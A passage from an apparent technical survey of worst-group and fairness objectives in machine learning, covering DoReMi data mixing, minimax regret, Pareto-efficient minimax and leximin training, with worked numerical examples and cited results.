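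Their method splits each class into easy and hard examples and trains a separate output for each. On Waterbirds, the hard branch captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for average training and 90.7% for group DRO with full labels. On CelebA, the figures were 86.1%, 40.3% and 89.3%. These benchmarks suit the method because each has a strong shortcut that is easy to learn. If the minority's features are just as easy to learn, the method can no longer use mistakes to identify the group. Delzer and Bender also found that an automatic tool for grouping images by the network's decision strategy performed poorly with complex features and very small groups.

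*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) instead uses a small reference set to weight each training example. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.9% with group labels for the reference set and 89.3% without them. Knowledge of the groups still helped in the second case, because the reference set was the Waterbirds validation data, in which the dataset's creators had deliberately balanced the backgrounds. With 30% of the reference labels wrong, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.5%.

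### Preference data

Since 2024, researchers have applied balls of this kind to human comparisons of chatbot responses, where developers rarely know which groups the annotators belong to. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) fits a reward model to the worst-case distribution within a fixed distance of the recorded comparisons, then makes the language model's training robust in a similar way. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) compared three kinds of ball and found that the chi-squared ball performed most consistently when preferences changed after training.

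*DARC* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies a chi-squared ball when choosing among its responses. This amounts to scoring each response by its average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. If the ball's radius $r$ is small enough, the penalty is $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the ratings. Suppose half of the annotators rate one response 10 and the other half rate it 4, while the two halves rate another response 7 and 5. The first response has the higher average, 7 against 6. With $r = 1$, the scores become 4 and 5, so the second response wins. These scores equal the ratings from the less satisfied half for each response, so here the penalty gives the same result as max-min between the two halves.

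Labelling errors are even harder to distinguish from examples of disadvantaged groups in preference data than in image data. If most annotators prefer one response, a vote for the other has a high loss whether it was a mistake or a sincere minority view. Discarding the examples with the highest losses, as DORO does, could therefore remove sincere minority votes along with the mistakes.

Recording who made each comparison helps. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes applying CVaR to annotators instead of single comparisons, which brings the objective close to group DRO. If each annotator makes many comparisons, occasional slips barely affect their average loss, but a consistent difference in taste keeps it high. An annotator who chooses at random would also have a high average loss, so distinguishing random annotators from a real minority requires looking for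 agreement among annotators, for example by clustering them by their choices.

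## DoReMi and regret objectives: measuring each group against a baseline

Like the coin-flip client, some kinds of text have a high loss under any model. Language models learn to predict the next word, and the next word of a contract is much easier to guess than the next word of a poem. If $P_g$ is the true distribution of text in group $g$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, the group loss splits into two parts:

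$$L_g(\theta) = H(P_g) + \mathrm{KL}(P_g \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(P_g)$ is the loss of a model that matches $P_g$ exactly, so training can reduce only the loss above this level. Suppose contracts have an entropy of 1.5 and poems 3.5, and the model's losses are 2.3 and 3.6. The max-min rule puts all the weight on poems, even though training can reduce their loss by at most 0.1 and could reduce the loss on contracts by up to 0.8.

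The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b_g$ from each group's loss before comparing the groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big( L_g(\theta) - b_g \big)$$

With utility $-L_g$, this is the equal-gains rule with a disagreement utility of $-b_g$. Using raw loss means choosing $b_g = 0$ for every group. Only the differences between the baselines matter, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the solution.

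### Topic baselines

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, studied how adding a lot of other text to the training data affects a model's performance on a small topic. A model trained only on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

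Topic CVaR first sorts the sentences into ten topics by the words they contain. An adversary then distributes weight over the topics but can give none of them more than its share of the data divided by $\alpha$, the same cap that ordinary CVaR puts on single examples. The method estimates each topic's entropy with a bigram model, which predicts every word from the one before it. Such a crude model overestimates the entropy, but this is harmless if the error is about the same for every topic. If, say, legal text depended much more than reviews on words further back, the legal baseline would be too high, and the language model being trained would seem to do better on legal text than it did.

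When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing about half of the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on the news, which has higher entropy, and the gains on reviews shrank. When the adversary could choose any set of sentences rather than topics, perplexity exceeded 80.

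Baselines alone did not make training stable. Oren and colleagues also kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 or above, gave every topic at least a tenth of its natural weight, and smoothed the losses over time.

### DoReMi: keeping the weights and discarding the model

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses baselines to decide how much of each kind of text a language model should train on. Its main dataset, the Pile, combines 22 sources, or domains, such as web pages, Wikipedia, code and scientific papers, and each domain is a group. The Pile's creators had chosen the default proportions largely by judgment.

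The method begins with a reference model of 280 million parameters, trained in the ordinary way on the default mixture. Next comes a proxy model of the same size, trained with group DRO on excess loss, the proxy's loss minus the reference model's on the same text. In every batch, each domain supplies about the same number of examples. For a domain whose examples contain $N_g$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the algorithm computes

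$$\lambda_g = \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{j=1}^{N_g} \max\{\ell_\theta(j) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(j),\, 0\}$$

and then updates the group weights:

$$q_g \leftarrow (1-c)\,\frac{q_g\, e^{\lambda_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\lambda_h}} + \frac{c}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of domains and $c = 0.001$. The proxy takes a training step on the weighted loss, and this cycle repeats for 200,000 steps. DoReMi then discards the proxy, which group DRO would normally return as its result, and keeps only the average of the domain weights over all the steps. In the last stage, the developers train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in these proportions.

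DoReMi raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on five question-answering and text-completion tasks from 20.0% with the default mixture to 26.6%, with one worked example given before each question. The model matched the default mixture's accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation used to train the large one, so DoReMi needed less than half the computation in total to reach the same accuracy.

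Loss also fell on all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their share. ArXiv papers, for instance, went from 10.5% of the mixture to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and learns little from very noisy text, so a developer can shift training towards the domains in between. They illustrate this with three artificial languages of three words each. The first always uses the same word, the second picks all three equally often, and the third uses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The model starts by guessing all the words equally. DoReMi gave the first language 39% of the weight and the third 61%. It gave none to the second, which is pure noise, whereas pure noise took all the weight in the coin-flip client example. The model trained with DoReMi's weights did better on all three languages than one trained on equal amounts of each.

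The baseline was essential to these results. In a test with 280-million-parameter models, the highest domain loss was 2.39 under the default mixture and 2.19 under DoReMi. When the researchers ran the algorithm on raw loss instead, the highest domain loss was 2.66, and no domain did better than under the default mixture. An exact max-min solution on raw loss could not have had a higher worst training loss than the default model, so the failure probably came from the search for the weights or from using their average to train a new model.

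The second of these problems also affects DoReMi with the baseline. Its final model minimizes a weighted average whose weights come from a max-min game solved by training a much smaller model. The max-min rule is a way to find a good mixture, but it doesn't guarantee that the large model's worst excess loss is as small as possible.

### Clipping, smoothing and averaging

The maximum in the formula for $\lambda_g$ clips negative excess losses to zero. Xie and colleagues clip them because the group DRO update requires non-negative losses, but clipping also slows the rate at which lagging domains come to dominate the weights. Once the proxy matches the reference on every token of a domain, that domain's weight stops growing, and it shrinks while the proxy is still behind on other domains. Without clipping, the weight would shrink faster the further the proxy pulled ahead of the reference, so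 the lagging domains would dominate sooner.

Noise can still have some influence because the algorithm clips each token's excess loss at zero separately. If the proxy does 0.6 worse than the reference on one token and 0.6 better on the next, the average excess loss is zero, but the clipped average is 0.3. A domain can therefore have a positive $\lambda_g$ even when the two models are equally good on average, and $\lambda_g$ is larger where their predictions fluctuate more.

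Smoothing adds $c/k$ to each weight at every step, which for the Pile is 0.0045%. One domain can still hold nearly all the weight for a while, but a domain at the minimum can regain a large weight in about 100 steps if its excess loss is 0.1 higher than everyone else's. Without a minimum, a domain that had lost weight for 10,000 steps could need about as long to recover. *ProMix* (2026), which applies the same scheme to training data for robots, leaves negative excess losses unclipped and instead adds a penalty that keeps every weight above zero. As that penalty approaches zero, all the weight moves to the domains with the largest excess loss.

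Averaging the weights over the whole run limits the effect of any short period when one domain dominates, but it also makes the result depend on the run's length. Xie and colleagues observed that some domains started with very high weights and lost them within 50,000 steps. A shorter run would have given those domains a larger share of the final mixture.

### How the result depends on the small models

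Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with reference and proxy models of 1 billion parameters. The default mixture was the same, but the weights came out very differently:

| Domain | Default | DoReMi, 280 million | DoReMi, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
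| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

DoReMi's domain weights improved the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at all four proxy sizes. The gain was 1.1 points with a 70-million-parameter proxy, 2.5 with 150 million, 6.5 with 280 million, and 2.3 with 1 billion. The headline result of 6.5 points therefore comes from the most favorable of the four sizes. The 1-billion-parameter proxy also did worse than an ordinary model of its size on every domain.

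The mixture used to train the reference also matters. If a domain is rare in that mixture, the reference may predict it poorly. The proxy can then match the reference easily, so the domain gets little weight. Iterated DoReMi tries to correct this by training a new reference on the weights from the previous round. On a second dataset, with eight domains, the share of conversations rose from 10% after one round to 22% after two, while forums fell from 16% to 4%. Only the second set of weights clearly improved accuracy over an equal mixture. The weights barely changed in the third round, but this shows only that they are consistent with the reference trained on them. A different starting mixture might converge to different weights.

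### What later studies found

Researchers who have rerun DoReMi since 2023 report smaller and less consistent gains. *DoGE* (2023) found that the share DoReMi assigned to CommonCrawl web pages rose from 27% to 38% when the proxy model grew from 60 to 82 million parameters. In *RegMix* (2024), DoReMi's published weights beat the Pile's default mixture on five of nine benchmarks, while training only on Pile-CC, the Pile's web subset, beat the default on six. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from using more web text, which a developer could do without a max-min objective.

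*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods with sampling every domain equally. DoReMi lowered average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three of six settings and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three, the only ones that included computer code. The paper attributes these failures partly to DoReMi's update, which treats each domain as if training on it affected no other, although training on one kind of text often helps with another. Average perplexity also gives more weight to hard domains. A rise of 0.1 in loss adds about 6.3 points to a perplexity of 60 but only 0.5 points to a perplexity of 5, so an objective that treats equal changes in loss alike can look bad on this measure.

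DoReMi also ignores how much text each domain contains, so giving a small domain a high weight can mean repeating it many times. UniMax, a simple rule, spreads training evenly over the domains but limits repeats. It beat all the other existing mixtures in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), including three versions of DoReMi with different reference mixtures. *TANDEM* (2026) reports that its method did about as well as DoReMi and others when data were plentiful, and significantly better when data were scarce.

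Results from 2026 are mixed. In *DataFlex* (2026), DoReMi had the lowest overall loss of three strategies, ahead of the dataset's natural proportions. With one model family it also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 0.45 points, but only to 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It favored the domains with the most data, which is unexpected for a method meant to protect neglected groups. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights swung widely during training and that it used 87 times as much compute as the paper's own search.

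According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the main weakness of such methods is that their weights transfer poorly. A developer who changes the model, the training settings or the list of domains must rerun the whole procedure. Many later methods instead train small models on several mixtures and fit a function that predicts the loss of any other mixture. These studies mostly judge a mixture by average loss or benchmark scores. They give good reasons to doubt DoReMi as a way to choose data mixtures, but they do not test whether it reduces the largest excess loss.

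### Minimax regret

A reference model is only one model that happens to exist, and a group may be able to do much better. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use the lowest loss that any available model could give each group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big( L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta') \Big)$$

In the paper's example, a model is a single number used as a guess, and the loss is the squared error. The first group's value is always 0.1, and the second group's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available guesses are 0.3 and 0.6.

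| Guess | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Max-min on raw losses selects 0.6, which saves the noisy group 0.03 and costs the other group 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which regret leads to the worse choice. With their small constant set to 0.01, three models have the following losses for two groups:

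| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects B, although C would lower the second group's loss by 0.5 and raise the first group's by only 0.01. This happens because model A is perfect for the first group, which gives both B and C high regret for that group. Without A, the first group's best loss would be 0.5, and minimax regret would select C. A therefore changes the result even though it is not selected, as an unchosen option can under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. A fixed reference model avoids this problem because its losses do not depend on which other models are available.

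### Estimating a group's best loss

To estimate the lowest achievable loss, the developer has to train a separate model for each group. As with clients that train alone, the estimate is least reliable for the smallest groups. Suppose a group has 20 examples, the best possible model would have a loss of 0.40 on new data, and the shared model has a loss of 0.50. The true regret is 0.10. A flexible model trained on the 20 examples might fit them almost perfectly, with a training loss of 0.05. Using that loss as the baseline gives a regret of 0.45, and this overestimate may cause the group to dominate training. The same model might have a loss of 0.70 on new data. Using that as the baseline gives a regret of −0.20, so the shared model appears to do better than the best possible model, and the group gets no help.

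Agarwal and Zhang's bound reflects the same difficulty. For separate groups with $n_g$ examples each, it limits every group's regret, with high probability, to

$$R^* + \max_h \; O\!\left( \sqrt{\frac{d}{n_h}} + \frac{d}{n_h} \right)$$

$R^*$ is the smallest worst-group regret that any model achieves, and $d$ grows with the complexity of the models and the number of groups. Because the guarantee depends on a maximum over groups, one tiny group loosens it for all of them.

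To prevent this, they propose dividing each group's regret by a number that is larger for groups with little data. With 10,000 examples in total, the divisor is 11 for a group with 1% of the data and about 2 for a group with 25%. The small group therefore counts as worse off only if its regret is more than five times the larger group's. Each group gets a guarantee that depends on its own amount of data, which helps most when one model is nearly best for everyone. Dividing regret this way is harder to accept as a rule of fairness, because it rescales utility to the disadvantage of small groups. The size adjustment in group DRO instead favors small groups by moving the zero point.

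Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, suggest a better way to estimate the baseline. A small group's specialist also trains on the other groups' data, at a reduced weight that the developer tunes on validation examples from the small group. This makes the specialist less likely to memorize a few examples, though the group still needs enough data for a reliable validation score.

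### Calibration constants

Słowik and Bottou treat all these baselines as instances of what they call calibration constants. Their objective has the same form as the one at the start of this section, with a constant $r_g$ for each group that the developer is free to choose. Raising a group's constant makes the group look better off and lowers its weight in training.

They prove that this freedom is very large. Take any model that is a local minimum of some weighted average of the group losses, and set each group's constant equal to its loss under that model. Every group then has an adjusted loss of zero. No nearby model can lower every group's loss, because that would also lower the weighted average. The model is therefore a local max-min solution for those constants. Even ordinary training on pooled data solves a max-min problem if one chooses the constants this way.

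Unless the developer states the constants, calling an objective max-min therefore rules out only models that could be improved for every group at once. Słowik and Bottou still prefer constants to weights for expressing what a developer wants, because constants have natural reference points. For example, people can debate whether a group's error rate should be within two points of what a dedicated model achieves, but it is hard to justify giving that group 30% of the weight.

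One of their examples is a group whose pictures come from bad cameras. A higher constant keeps this group from dominating training, but the proper solution is to buy better cameras.

### Three baselines for the same losses

The following invented losses are for a language model partway through training, a reference model, and models trained for individual groups. The reference is an older general model. The last column of losses comes from separate models, each trained for one group alone.

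| Group | Current model | Reference model | Group's own best model | Excess loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | **3.5** | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Computer code | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | **0.4** | 0.5 |
| Dialect interviews | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | **0.9** |

The worst-off group, shown in bold, is different for each baseline. The poems are worst off with a baseline of zero, although training could lower their loss by only 0.1. Code is worst off relative to the older reference model, because that is where the current model's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. The dialect interviews are worst off relative to each group's own best model, because the current model predicts them far worse than a dedicated model would.

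A baseline of zero, as in the coin-flip example, suits a developer who will bear the actual loss. The reference model suits a developer who is replacing a model already in use and wants no group to end up worse off. Each group's own best model suits a developer who wants to spread the extra loss from sharing a single model evenly across groups, provided the estimates of those models' losses are good.

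### When the baseline was already unfair

The dialect interviews illustrate the main objection to reference models. The older model also predicted them badly, perhaps because its training data contained few of them, and its high loss now makes the current model look acceptable. Excess loss is always the difference between two regrets:

$$L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}}) = \text{Regret}_g(\theta) - \text{Regret}_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

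Suppose training continues until every group's loss is 0.1 below the reference model's. The equal-gains rule then treats all three groups as equally well served, even though regret is 0.1 for poems, zero for code and still 0.7 for the dialect interviews. In bargaining terms, the disagreement point is the status quo, so equal gains preserve any unfairness already in it. The same concern applies to preference training, where the reference model often supplies the baseline.

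Switching to regret solves this case but not the general problem. If the interviews were badly transcribed, or too few to train a good specialist, the group's own best model might also have a loss of 2.8. The regret would then be only 0.1, and this baseline would hide the group's high loss too.

Słowik and Bottou reply that the developer should first train the best possible model for each group separately, as a baseline, and check whether its performance would be acceptable. If it would not, there is no point in using a max-min objective, since no shared model of the same kind can do better for that group than its own best model. The developer should instead find out why the performance is poor and collect better data or change the model. The developer should train a shared model to come close to all the baselines only when every baseline is acceptable.

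This is a good answer to the charge that baselines hide unfairness, because the developer must state what is acceptable before training begins. That is easier for a speech recognizer, where one can say how many misheard words a speaker should have to tolerate, than for a language model, where few people could say what loss per word is acceptable for a dialect. The check also covers only the groups that someone thought to list, so Słowik and Bottou advise releasing the system on a trial basis first, looking for patterns among its worst errors, and starting again if these reveal a group the developer missed.

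## Minimax and lexicographic fairness: improving the groups that are not worst off

The max-min rule ranks models only by the loss of the worst-off group. If one model gives three groups losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the rule ranks the two equally because both have a highest loss of 0.4. Yet the second model is much better for the second group and no worse for the others.

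A model is Pareto efficient if no other available model is better for some group and worse for none. The first model is not Pareto efficient, but it may still be weakly Pareto optimal, which *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) defines to mean that no other model lowers every group's loss at once. Every max-min solution is weakly Pareto optimal, because a model that lowered every group's loss would also lower the highest one.

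The same waste can occur outside machine learning. In an example from *Fairly Wired*, three households each need 2 kilowatts and the station supplies 4. The line to household 2 runs through household 1, so household 2 has power only when household 1 does. Households 2 and 3 therefore cannot have power at the same time, and the most that every household can be guaranteed is power half the time. Household 1 could have power all the time while households 2 and 3 take turns. But switching household 1 off during household 3's turn would satisfy the max-min rule equally well.

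### Why training stops below the maximum

At the solution of the max-min game, the adversary puts weight only on groups with the highest loss. Every other group has zero weight, so its loss is not part of what the learner minimizes, though it can still fall as a side effect of training on the worst-off groups.

A model with two parameters makes this concrete. Let

$$L_1 = 0.4 + a^2, \qquad L_2 = 0.1 + b^2$$

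The parameter $b$ might stand for vocabulary that only the second group uses. The first group's loss cannot fall below 0.4, so every model with $a = 0$ and $b^2 \le 0.3$ is a max-min solution. Suppose the algorithm from agnostic federated learning starts at $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$ with equal group weights, and uses step sizes of 0.1 for the model and 1 for the weights. The second group's loss starts at 0.35, and each step lowers it a little but also moves weight to the first group. After seven steps the second group's weight is zero, and its loss stays at about 0.195 however long training continues. Ordinary training, which keeps the weights fixed, lowers that loss to 0.1. The first group's loss is 0.4 in both cases.

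The example contradicts the claim by Mohri and colleagues that their method harms other groups only when doing so helps the worst-off group. *M$^2$FGB* (2025), which applies max-min training to decision trees, makes a similar claim for convex problems. Both losses in the example are convex, yet the second group has almost twice its loss under ordinary training, and the first group gains nothing.

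The claim does hold when the max-min solution is unique. A model that was better for one group and worse for none would be a second max-min solution, so it cannot exist. The solution is unique if, for instance, the worst-off group's loss is strictly convex in all the parameters, which rules out a parameter like $b$ that has no effect on that group. Large neural networks rarely meet this condition, since many parameter settings fit the same group equally well. How much avoidable loss remains in practice depends on the algorithm. If the group weights move in smaller steps, the second group keeps its weight for longer and its loss ends closer to 0.1.

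### Positive weights prevent waste

A model that minimizes a weighted sum of the group losses is always Pareto efficient if every weight is positive. Let $\theta^*$ minimize $\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$ with every $w_g > 0$, and suppose some other model $\theta'$ were better for group $h$ and worse for none. Then

$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta') \;\le\; \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta^*) - w_h\big(L_h(\theta^*) - L_h(\theta')\big) \;<\; \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta^*)$$

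This contradicts the assumption that $\theta^*$ has the smallest weighted sum. The proof requires $w_h$ to be positive but does not require convexity. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the two models at the start of this section tie at 0.4. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, they score 0.398 and 0.396, so the better model has the smaller sum.

A solution that gives a group zero weight can be Pareto inefficient, but it isn't always. In the coin-flip example, the agnostic solution gives the constant client zero weight and is still Pareto efficient, because any change to the model would raise the coin-flip client's loss.

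### Minimax Pareto fairness

In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) build efficiency into the rule by choosing, from only the Pareto-efficient classifiers, the one with the lowest worst-group loss. They say such a classifier does "no unnecessary harm", because no group's loss can be lowered without raising another's.

Their algorithm, APStar, searches for the right weights instead of searching for a classifier directly. It repeats four steps:

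1. Train a classifier to minimize the weighted sum of group losses under the current weights.
2. If its worst group loss is the lowest so far, save the classifier and make that loss the new target.
3. List the groups whose loss is at or above the target.
4. Move the weights part of the way towards an equal split among the listed groups.

Suppose three groups start with equal weights and group A is worst off. With one natural setting, the first move goes halfway towards A, so A's weight rises to 2/3 and the others' fall to 1/6. If B alone is now above the target, the next move goes a third of the way towards B, giving weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The moves keep shrinking until the algorithm finds an improvement, after which they can grow again. No weight reaches zero, so every classifier in the search is Pareto efficient, provided that training finds the minimum. Each set of weights requires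 a full training run, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights after every gradient step.

Martinez and colleagues state that when the models and losses are convex, every efficient classifier minimizes a weighted sum with positive weights. The coin-flip example is a small exception, because its agnostic solution requires a weight of exactly zero on the constant client. Positive weights can get arbitrarily close to that solution, so restricting the search to them does little harm.

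Their hardest test was predicting from clinical notes whether a patient in intensive care would die. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome, and included outcome because a classifier trained in the ordinary way did badly on the patients who died.

| Accuracy | Worst group | Average of the eight groups | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 19.0% | 61.9% | 89.5% |
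| Equal sampling of groups | 66.8% | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| Minimax Pareto | 72.6% | 78.3% | 76.2% |

As with group DRO on images, equal weighting accounts for most of the gain. On photographs of skin lesions, the worst group's Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities, fell from 1.38 under average training to 0.64 under equal sampling and 0.56 under the minimax Pareto method. On the Adult income data, all methods performed about equally well. These comparisons leave out a plain max-min classifier, so they don't measure how much the efficiency condition contributes.

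Requiring Pareto efficiency also leaves some ties unbroken. Group losses of (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.05) can both be efficient, and both have a highest loss of 0.4.

### Average error under a cap

One way to break such ties is by overall error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, first find the lowest achievable worst-group error, then let the developer set a cap $\gamma$ at or above it and solve

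$$\min_\theta \; \sum_k p_k L_k(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_k(\theta) \le \gamma \text{ for every group } k$$

The learner minimizes $\sum_k (p_k + \lambda_k) L_k$, where $p_k$ is again group $k$'s share of the data. The extra weight $\lambda_k$ starts at zero, rises while group $k$ is above the cap, and falls back towards zero otherwise. A group below the cap keeps its ordinary weight $p_k$, so training continues to improve it. The solution is Pareto efficient, because a model that was better for one group and worse for none would also satisfy the cap and have a lower overall error.

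Raising the cap improves average performance but gives the worst-off group less protection. GR-DPO, a later method for language models, has a parameter with a similar purpose. On the COMPAS reoffending data, Diana and colleagues capped each group's false-positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were predicted to. The model with the lowest overall error had a worst-group false-positive rate of about 0.37. A cap of 0.05 raised overall error to 0.39, and a cap of zero raised it to 0.44. Minimizing the worst group's false-positive rate alone would be useless here, because a model that never predicts reoffending has a rate of zero for every group.

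The guarantee for the capped version is much weaker. With four groups and a tolerance of 0.1, it requires 291,600 rounds of training, compared with 70 for the guarantee on finding the worst-group minimum. Both procedures return a randomized model, which picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction.

*OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, offers a similar option that maximizes the lowest group accuracy and then overall accuracy. The paper also notes that some ordinary models are already max-min optimal, so a max-min method cannot improve on them for the worst group.

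### Leximin, round by round

Breaking ties by overall error gives priority to the worst-off group and applies the utilitarian rule to everyone else. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, instead use leximin, which extends the same priority to the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on.

To compare two models under leximin, sort each model's group losses from highest to lowest and find the first position where the two lists differ. The model with the lower loss there is better. Let $L_{(j)}(\theta)$ be the $j$-th highest group loss and $\mathcal{H}_0$ the set of all available models. Round $j$ then computes

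$$\gamma_j = \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{H}_{j-1}} L_{(j)}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{H}_j = \{\theta \in \mathcal{H}_{j-1} : L_{(j)}(\theta) = \gamma_j\}$$

Lexicographic fairness chooses a model in rounds. The first round applies the ordinary max-min rule. Each later round keeps only the models that tied in the previous round and minimizes the next-highest group loss among them.

Suppose a developer can distribute 8 units of capacity among three groups, and each unit lowers one group's loss by 0.1. Group A's loss starts at 0.6 and cannot go below 0.4, group B's starts at 0.5 and cannot go below 0.3, and group C's starts at 0.6 and cannot go below 0.1.

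- Round 1 minimizes the highest loss. Group A's limit makes this 0.4, and bringing all three groups down to 0.4 takes 5 units.
- Round 2 minimizes the second-highest loss while the highest stays at 0.4. Group B's limit makes this 0.3, and bringing B and C down to 0.3 takes 2 more units.
- Round 3 minimizes the lowest loss. The last unit goes to C, whose loss falls to 0.2.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
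| Max-min, with 3 units unused | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Max-min, then overall error (C supplies most of the data) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Leximin | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A leximin solution is always Pareto efficient. If another model lowered one group's loss without raising any other group's, its sorted list of losses would be lower at some position and higher at none, so leximin would rank it higher.

### When a tiny error changes the answer

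Diana and colleagues show that exact leximin is fragile, using an example with two classifiers and all random mixtures of them. The first classifier has group errors of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second has (0.502, 0, 0.5). Only the first achieves the lowest possible worst-group error, so leximin selects it.

Suppose the developer overestimates that lowest error by 0.001, which could easily happen with a limited sample. An even mixture of the two classifiers, with errors of (0.501, 0.25, 0.25), then counts as a tie in the first round. It wins the second round because its second-highest error is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The overestimate of 0.001 has raised the third group's error from 0 to 0.25. The leximin solution on the training data can therefore differ greatly from the one for the whole population.

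Diana and colleagues adopt a definition that allows slack of up to $\alpha$ in each round and accepts a model if it is nearly optimal for at least one choice of slacks. This definition is stable because it accepts both the first classifier and the even mixture. Requiring each sorted error to be within $\alpha$ of its exact leximin value would not work here, because the even mixture misses the third value by 0.25.

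The exact answer is probably not fairer anyway. Leximin leaves the second group with an error of 0.5 instead of 0.25 to spare the first group an increase of 0.001. This is the same absolute priority that makes max-min demanding, applied in every round.

A second difficulty is computational, because a limit on the second-highest loss is not a convex constraint. Two models with errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both have a second-highest error of zero, but an even mixture of them has a second-highest error of 0.25. Diana and colleagues therefore limit the sum of the $j$ highest losses. In the capacity example, the limits are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. When there is no slack, these limits select the same models as the original definition. Applying them to every possible set of groups gives over a million constraints for 20 groups, but sorting the losses reduces the check to 20 sums.

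Each round is again a game. An auditor finds the set of groups that exceeds its limit by the most and places the whole penalty on it, and a learner adjusts the model in response. For convex problems such as linear regression, the method runs in polynomial time. The number of steps grows roughly as $j^4/\alpha^4$, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 16. For classification, the method assumes a solver for ordinary weighted classification problems, and the bound is too large to be useful in practice. With 10,000 examples, a smallest group of 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 3.7 trillion steps for the first round alone, though an actual run might converge much sooner.

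The approximate definition does carry over to new data. If every model's error on every group is within $\beta$ of its true value, a model that satisfies the first $\ell$ rounds with tolerance $\alpha$ on the sample satisfies them on the population with tolerance

$$\alpha' = \alpha + 2\ell\beta$$

With three rounds, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the new tolerance is 0.13. Small groups make $\beta$ large, and each additional round increases the tolerance, so the later rounds mean little unless every group has plenty of data.

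### Cheaper substitutes

A developer who mainly wants to avoid waste can add a small average term to the max-min objective:

$$\min_\theta \; (1-c)\max_g L_g(\theta) + \frac{c}{k} \sum_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups. This is equivalent to requiring the adversary to give every group a weight of at least $c/k$, much as DoReMi's smoothing does. The solution is Pareto efficient. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and $c = 0.001$, the worst-off group's loss is at most about 0.001 higher than under the strict rule. However, the term is utilitarian among the remaining groups. In the capacity example, it scores (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) equally because the losses have the same sum. Minimizing the q-fair objective also gives a Pareto efficient solution for any finite $q$, since the objective falls whenever any group's loss falls.

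Ordered weights come closer to leximin. The developer sorts the group losses and gives the highest loss the largest weight, the second-highest a smaller one, and so on:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_j w_j L_{(j)}(\theta), \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_k > 0$$

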